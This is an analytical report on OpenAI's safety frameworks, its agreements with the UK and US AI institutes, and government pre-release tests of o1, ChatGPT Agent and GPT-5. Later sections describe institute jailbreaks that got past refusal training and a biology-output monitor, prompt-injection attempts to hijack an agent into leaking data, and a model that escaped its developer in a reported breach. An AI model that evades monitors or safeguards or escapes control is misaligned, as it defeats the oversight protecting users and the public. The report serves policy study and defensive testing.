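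In the fourth section, on security research, OpenAI and the government agreed that they "will collaborate" to understand models' capabilities and security risks, and to reduce those risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the UK institute, work to improve the government's knowledge of models, joint safety research and the development of safeguards. The parties did not promise access to any particular model or set a date for the new programme, and they described the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding.

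The memorandum therefore added little to the institute's right to see models. TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* noted that OpenAI was already sharing frontier models with the institute for safety evaluations. The institute had also been testing ChatGPT Agent's safeguards for about two months when Altman and Kyle signed. The information-sharing programme could still be valuable, because technical information from a model's developer might help testers work out why the model behaves as it does, while sending it questions only shows them how it behaves.

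The memorandum also gave Kyle's department two interests in OpenAI. It was responsible for the institute that tested the company's models, and it hoped that OpenAI would invest in Britain and help modernise public services. There is no evidence that this affected any test. But a department that wants a company to build data centres might be slower to criticise its products, and the memorandum includes no arrangement for keeping the two roles separate.

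In 2026 OpenAI did better than Anthropic on access, at least in one case. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without testing by the UK institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Sunak, both companies had made the same promise in June 2023.

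American policy may also limit how early Britain gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that Trump's June 2026 order envisages developers voluntarily showing a model to the US government before any other trusted partner. A developer that followed this sequence would have to delay its launch or give British testers less time.

### The Seoul commitments

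The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced a promise about what companies should do when a model is dangerous, whoever tests it. The 16 original signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More companies had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government.

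Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company couldn't keep them there, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in words quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models.

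This went well beyond the White House list, which did not oblige companies to act on test results. But each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, as the law firm Freshfields noted in its summary. Companies were supposed to take advice from governments, but one that set its thresholds very high could comply without ever having to stop.

The Seoul commitments did not strengthen the promise of access either. Companies agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

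### How OpenAI's Framework compares

OpenAI had met the most visible Seoul requirement, publishing a safety framework, before it signed. In a statement for the Bletchley summit, it announced its plan for a Preparedness Framework and described a new team to run it. It published *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. Under the framework, OpenAI would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue to develop only models that scored "high" or lower. These limits were close to what the companies promised in Seoul.

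The beta was still in force when the deadline passed in February 2025, and OpenAI replaced it that April. The table compares the Seoul commitments with the new version.

| Promise made in Seoul | OpenAI's Framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Define intolerable risks | High and Critical levels for three kinds of ability. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. |
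| Explain how to keep risks below the thresholds | Staff write reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and OpenAI's leaders decide. |
| Do not deploy if risks stay too high | No release at High or above until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. |
| Do not develop if risks stay too high | At Critical, halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. |
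| Assign enough resources and responsibility | A board committee oversees decisions, and employees can report suspected violations. |
| Be open about implementation | OpenAI publishes test results for major releases but may summarise or redact them. |

Some of the thresholds are quite precise. For AI self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research so much that a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether progress had been that fast.

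OpenAI is much less precise about what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Its levels measure what a model can do, but the companies in Seoul promised to limit the risk that remains after safeguards, and OpenAI has not set a figure for that risk. A model counts as below the limit if the Safety Advisory Group finds its safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice. An outsider could therefore discover that a model had reached the High level but would struggle to show that OpenAI should not have released it.

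When OpenAI dropped persuasion in the April revision, it argued that the problem needs solutions across society and doesn't meet its criteria for severe harm. It also reclassified nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that a highly persuasive model would be too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to society, and worried that the company would postpone work on such risks until it was too late. These changes did not break the Seoul commitments, because the companies had not agreed on a list of risks.

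### The clause about rivals

The most disputed addition in April 2025 was OpenAI's statement, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Framework itself extends this to a rival's model at the Critical level.

OpenAI set conditions for lowering its requirements. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

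OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI can reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a competing product, strict controls on ChatGPT will frustrate legitimate users without doing much to stop attackers. The requirement to announce an adjustment is also useful, because a company under commercial pressure might otherwise weaken its safeguards quietly.

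Fortune reported that critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The obvious concern is a race to the bottom. OpenAI tried to prevent one by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but if the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would meet that requirement. The condition on overall risk would then be nearly the only effective limit, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

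That condition could also let small increases in risk add up across companies. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%, and a less protected OpenAI model would raise it to 5.1%. OpenAI could reasonably call the extra 0.1 points insignificant. If five more companies each added 0.1 points on the same reasoning, the chance would reach 5.6%.

OpenAI can argue that this is compatible with the Seoul commitments, because companies promised there to limit the risks posed by their own models, and its model would add only 0.1 points. A stricter reader would answer that the commitments make no exception for a rival's behaviour. The companies signed together partly so that none of them would have to choose between safety and keeping up with the others.

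Under a less noticed passage that may matter more in practice, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to announce a change appears only in the clause about adjusting requirements, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's conduct in an ordinary release decision without telling anyone.

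### The 2026 rewrite and the halt rule

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document covers "harmful manipulation", so a risk close to persuasion returned to OpenAI's published policies.

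On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was also introducing safeguards earlier in development.

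One change requires OpenAI to monitor the training of its most capable models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

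OpenAI's policy uses capability thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs, so underestimating a model's abilities can leave it with too little protection. The company now requires monitoring for every model above a general level of ability, even if tests have not found a specific danger, which can reduce this problem.

Astra was also the first test of the rule to halt development at Critical. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused one type of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many projects involving Astra until they met a tougher security standard. These measures were costly and went further than anything the White House commitments required. But they covered only part of OpenAI's work on Astra, while the Framework calls for a halt to "further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

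OpenAI could reply that Astra's rating was still uncertain in August. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and wrote that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. It released the model that month. Whether OpenAI followed the halt rule depends on whether its safeguards by then amounted to the missing standard. OpenAI was responsible for writing that standard, so it could also decide when the halt ended. In April 2025 it had expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document two weeks before it gave Astra that rating.

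The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The companies promised in Seoul to assign sufficient resources to their safety policies. Whether a team exists is a poor measure of those resources, and figures for staff and computing power would be more useful.

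On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current protections, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release. It is unclear whether the rewritten Framework will keep the clause about rivals.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. The companies in Seoul had each set their own thresholds. Shared thresholds would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by being less careful, which is the problem OpenAI's clause about rivals was meant to address. But Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the standards and what role governments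 would have. Pachocki acknowledged that scores on perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure of ability, are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

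## The agreement with the US institute and its renegotiation

OpenAI and the US government had a signed memorandum of understanding on 29 August 2024, 14 months after a British prime minister announced in a speech that OpenAI had promised Britain early access to its models. They have since renegotiated the memorandum under a new US president, and the institute involved now has a new name and a narrower role.

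### The senators' letter

OpenAI's reputation on safety suffered in the summer of 2024. The two leaders of its Superalignment team had resigned in May, and in July The Washington Post reported that the company had rushed its testing of GPT-4o. On 22 July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products) before deployment. They also asked whether it would honour its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, and whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former staff from criticising the company.

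Altman replied on X on 1 August that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US institute early access to its next foundation model. He said the company would allocate at least 20% of its computing power "to safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI had originally promised that share to one team working on one problem, so under Altman's wording almost anything the company called safety work could count. Altman also said that OpenAI had dropped the terms that stopped former staff from criticising it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent the senators a separate letter defending OpenAI's safety procedures.

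The senators' letter probably didn't cause the agreement, since Altman's post implied that talks were already under way and Anthropic signed a memorandum with the institute at the same time. But the letter led OpenAI to promise access publicly four weeks before it signed, which would have made it awkward to back out.

### What the memorandum covers

According to NIST, the memorandum would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and OpenAI would also do joint research on how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI.

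The promise was broader than Altman's on X, which covered only the next foundation model, but NIST did not define "major new model". It also wrote that the memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access, which is weaker than requiring OpenAI to provide it. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, outsiders could not have shown that this broke the agreement.

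NIST's announcement only summarised the memorandum, and neither side appears to have published the full text. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no right for the institute to publish its findings and no power to delay a release. It also does not specify whether OpenAI must supply a version with its safeguards removed. The memorandum itself may include some of these terms, although a power to delay is unlikely in a document of this kind.

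The lack of a right to publish did not matter at first, because the American and British institutes published the results of their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It mattered more once the US institute stopped publishing its reports in 2026, because the public had no agreed terms on publication to cite.

### A new name and a narrower job

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The institute had grown out of that order but stayed open, since the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it running. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

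The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security" (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). The department told the institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess both American and foreign AI systems. It also told the institute, which tested OpenAI's models, to help guard American technology, including OpenAI's, against burdensome regulation by other governments.

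This changed less in practice than Lutnick's language suggested. As Tom's Hardware notes, the institute kept testing models for the same national security dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework already covered these subjects. OpenAI also kept giving the institute early access to models, including ChatGPT Agent that summer. The biggest loss was in coverage of societal risks such as bias, which had been on the White House list of July 2023. The department's examples also left out the danger of AI agents escaping their developers' control, which became OpenAI's most serious problem a year later.

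Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute a clearer role by making CAISI the lead body for assessing AI risks to national security and part of a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem". It also asked regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. An agency with legal powers could then act on the institute's findings, which the institute had no power to do itself.

### The renegotiation of May 2026

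On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same statement, NIST said that earlier partnerships had been "renegotiated" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Tom's Hardware identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its claim that every major American frontier laboratory now took part is slightly overstated, because Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

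The new texts don't appear to be public either. NIST described the agreements as a group, so it is hard to tell which terms apply to OpenAI. According to its statement:

- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.
- The government may test models both before and after release.
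- The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is required to do so. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations involved OpenAI, or how many took place before a release.

Classified testing may be the most valuable addition. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to compare the model's answers with information that most of OpenAI's staff aren't allowed to see. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risks under its Framework in 2025 partly for this reason. Classified testing could let the government examine a danger that the company can't easily test for itself. However, the public is unlikely to see the results, and OpenAI's own engineers may get only part of them.

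The institute was also working on trust between testers and companies. In March it had joined the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the institute's director but lost the job after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of AI. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned within months.

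These changes weaken OpenAI's agreement, though OpenAI did not cause them. Congress has never passed a law establishing the institute, so the Commerce Department can rename it, redirect it or close it. Even if OpenAI kept every promise in the memorandum, the access would be of little use without experienced staff to run the tests.

### The executive order of June 2026

While the institute was renegotiating, the White House was planning another way to gain access to unreleased models. It was reacting mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws that spring. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and an early draft would have made review compulsory, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware.

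The White House had softened the order to a voluntary one by late May, when it invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it, but it then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main difference was that the maximum period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30.

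The text of the order gives federal agencies 60 days to design a framework that works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
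3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

A developer can decline any of these steps. Only the agencies have duties under the order.

The 30 days end when the first trusted partner receives the model, which could be well before public release. Suppose OpenAI plans to give a model to a dozen security companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. If OpenAI treated the 30 days as exclusive testing time, the government would have the model to itself only until 1 October, but the order does not stop officials from continuing to test until the public release.

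Sacks changed his mind about the order once the review period was shorter. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying releases. He wrote that they could run the government's review alongside their other preparations, and that it would apply only to models with a big jump in cyber abilities. If he is right, taking part is little burden for OpenAI. But the shorter period also leaves the company less time to respond to problems found late. If officials found a serious one on day 25, OpenAI would have five days to fix it or would have to postpone the release voluntarily.

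*OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said that week it would comply. The framework it promised to join was unfinished, so OpenAI could not have known which of its models would count or what form of access the government would want. The promise was a useful public signal, especially after other technology leaders had fought the order, but it was too vague to test at the time.

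The order also left OpenAI with two overlapping arrangements. NIST's institute is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact with the government, but NIST is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult on the framework.

| | Agreement with the US institute | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The institute, with help from other agencies | The NSA's director decides which models count; the order doesn't name the agency that tests them |
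| Subjects | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber abilities |
| Models covered | "Major new models", with no public definition | Models above a classified threshold |
| Time before release | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None |

The framework therefore adds something for models with dangerous cyber abilities, but nothing for models whose main danger is biological. OpenAI's agreement with the institute still has to cover those models.

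### Objections to the order

Some critics thought the order too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reports. Others doubted that it was really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, referred to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such an order to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), concluded that the order does not make approval compulsory but seems intended to get a similar result through voluntary participation.

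The administration's treatment of Anthropic supports Thierer's suspicion to some extent. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A company that had watched this happen to a rival might not feel free to refuse a request for early access. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies it was in conflict with. There is no evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, which had been giving the government access to models for almost two years.

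The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard for a covered model and to decide whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for the partners and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would slow the process, but it wouldn't require publishing the secret parts of the test.

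### Where federal testing stood at the end of 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, roughly on schedule. It did not release the document, the testing measures or the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It does not appear to have published the framework since, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its June promise.

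MeriTalk reported that federal review was still voluntary in mid-November, and that appears not to have changed by early December. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. It would also cover released models that a company substantially modifies, which could close the gap between the version testers see and the version customers use. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That is a reasonable protection against endless delay, but the quality of the review would then depend heavily on the reviewers' budget.

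Officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring the institute more influence and money. The head of NIST was also serving as the institute's acting director.

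Trump's order of 29 September uses "Super Intelligence", the term in the institute's latest name, CAISSI, for today's technology. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost everything. According to the text quoted in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the conservative news site RedState, current systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The next day NIST updated its general web page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), which describes familiar work on testing, guidelines and standards. The name doesn't mean that the institute tests only superhuman systems, or that OpenAI's agreement now covers fewer models.

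The public can still see some work connected with the institute. In October its partner Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark shows outsiders how someone might test a model, but they would need the institute's reports to learn how OpenAI's models did.

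### Federal testing as an argument against state law

OpenAI has supported federal testing while opposing state laws, often in the same documents. Supporters can see this as cooperation with the government best able to test its models, while critics can see it as an offer of access in return for relief from laws that would bind the company.

The critics' first evidence came from the timing of the 2024 memorandum. That August, California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. On 21 August Kwon wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government rather than a patchwork of state laws. Eight days later Altman welcomed the memorandum on X, adding that "we think it's important that this happens at the national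 level". The legislature passed the bill that week, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government in its submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan. The government would receive access and information "in exchange for" relief from the 781 AI bills that OpenAI had counted in state legislatures that year. OpenAI suggested that a redesigned US institute could run the partnership.

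That August OpenAI sent Newsom a more specific proposal, asking California to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI, so it could have met the state's legal requirements through a memorandum that the public couldn't read, made with an institute that had no power to penalise it. California did not accept this. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, lets the state recognise equivalent federal standards for reporting safety incidents, but a private testing agreement doesn't exempt a company from the law.

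The Trump administration has been more sympathetic. Under its Action Plan, agencies were to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order alone, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. OpenAI agreed to follow the June 2026 order on early access even though it doesn't override state laws.

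OpenAI has also supported the institute without being offered regulatory relief in return. In July 2024 it endorsed a Senate bill to establish the institute in law. By August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight might have preferred an underfunded tester with no permanent head. But a respected federal institute could also strengthen the argument against state laws, so OpenAI's support doesn't rule out the commercial motive.

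In November 2026 OpenAI also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic and other companies, promising to allow some independent testing of its models. Canada, France and four other countries signed, but the US government did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. None of the signing governments can exempt OpenAI from an American state law. It is still unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

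OpenAI has a strong case that the federal government should lead on testing. States have no access to classified information about weapons, and having all 50 test the same model separately would be wasteful. New York announced its own testing programme in November, with more than 80 scientists. Its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so they can't examine an unreleased model as the federal institute can.

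The case is much weaker as a reason to remove state laws, because those laws mostly require other things. California's SB 53 makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar disclosures and give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. OpenAI's federal agreement requires none of this, as far as outsiders can tell. State and federal oversight can also operate together. SB 53 had been in force for four months when OpenAI's renegotiated agreement became public, and a month later OpenAI promised to follow Trump's order as well.

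## Government tests in 2024 and 2025: o1, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI and the US institute have never published their agreement, so the government tests are better evidence of what early access meant in practice. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a detailed report on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In 2025 they tried to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and left OpenAI to publish the findings.

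### The joint test of o1

The two institutes ran separate tests on o1 and shared their findings with OpenAI before it released the model on 5 December 2024. They published the findings on 18 December in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In a longer technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had only a "limited period of access", but did not give its dates or length.

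OpenAI gave the testers an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their instructions and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They then ran the full set of tests, fixed more problems and ran them all again. Experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the American hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

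The tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. To find out what o1 would add to the tools people already had, the institutes also tested four models then on sale: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks, technical non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
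| Hacking tasks, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning | UK | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the three hacking rows, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The other rows show average results for a single attempt. On the American test of improving a machine-learning model, 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching the best human result.

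The American hacking result was the only sign of a new ability. The margin of error on each score was about eight percentage points, so a ten-point lead would not prove much by itself. But o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one.

The British hacking scores are harder to interpret. The UK institute had only 13 tasks at apprentice level (the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience), so a gap of ten points is about one task. The technical report's summary gives o1's score as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's web page both give 36%, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

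On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, o1 did worse than human experts in four of the five categories the US institute tested, and about as well in the fifth, reading data from tables. It did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialised software. Its scores generally fell when the testers removed the answer choices from some of these questions, so the multiple-choice format had probably made it look more capable. The US institute was unsure how these scores related to real-world risk. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

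US AISI and UK AISI called the findings preliminary and expected users to find better ways of using o1. The British testers said they couldn't estimate the upper limit of its hacking ability in the time they had. Only two of their tasks were at expert level, and none required the skills of a state's hackers. The faults in the early version may also have lowered some scores. In one set of British tasks involving faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview.

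The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe or appropriate to release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in o1's system card but wrote that they were "not included in this report". The results came out almost two weeks later.

Neither the institutes nor OpenAI described any change to o1 as a result of the tests. This isn't surprising, because the institutes were mainly measuring the model's abilities rather than looking for faults that OpenAI could repair. The scores are now out of date, because within 21 months OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that it rated Critical in cybersecurity.

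### ChatGPT Agent: two flaws found after release

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. The product can browse the web, run programs and act on websites where its user has logged in, so an attacker who took control of it could act in the user's name.

Before the release, the US institute studied how the system was built. Its staff also received prototypes so that they could attack the safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). They had to use specific queries that OpenAI provided. OpenAI did not report what the institute found in that exercise.

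The institute made its main discovery later, when its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in the released product. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The institute's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wrote that the institute reported the problem immediately and that OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

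A quick test might have missed the danger. According to OpenAI, the institute's staff first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, and realised only after further analysis that those protections could be bypassed. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial mistake to OpenAI's engineers instead, but it was summarising OpenAI's post, which is the better source on this point.

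Before the release, OpenAI had brought in several cybersecurity organisations, which tried to hijack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in content such as web pages. In OpenAI's own tests, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of one set of cases, but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. These figures leave out the product's other defences, such as filters and requests for the user's confirmation. The two flaws reached customers despite the testing by OpenAI and the outside organisations.

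If the US institute had attacked the full product before the launch, OpenAI might have fixed the flaws before anyone was exposed. But testers can't find every flaw in a prototype, because developers keep changing a product until it is released and sometimes afterwards. OpenAI did not say when the flaws were found, so it is unclear how long customers were exposed. It also did not say whether anyone else had found or used the flaws, or how many attempts the 50% success rate was based on.

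### Safeguards against biological misuse

The UK institute's work from May to August 2025 was relevant to OpenAI's own rules, which required sufficient safeguards before OpenAI released a model it was treating as having High capability in biology and chemistry. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent this way, and later GPT-5's main reasoning model.

As part of those safeguards, OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second AI model, the monitor, which checked whether an answer was too dangerous to show. Staff and automated systems also looked for suspicious users and banned them. In OpenAI's own tests, the filter caught 96% of biology conversations and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. About a third of the monitor's alarms were false.

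The British testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI made this easier by giving them "helpful-only" models, which it had not trained to refuse, so they could study the other safeguards separately. They could also read the monitor's written reasoning, which helped them find its weaknesses.

The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI made repairs, and the institute tried again. The first rounds used o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. In July, OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would send the institute the updated system for more testing.

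OpenAI responded to some of the institute's reports by changing the product or how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its filters further. It also used a set of the institute's jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving. Testing the whole product was especially useful because the institute found configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

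Government testers found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusal training without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the harmful answers, but one jailbreak got past every layer of the biological safeguards. The testers reported it to OpenAI, which wrote in the GPT-5 system card that the jailbreak "is being patched". OpenAI therefore released GPT-5 in August while it was still fixing the problem.

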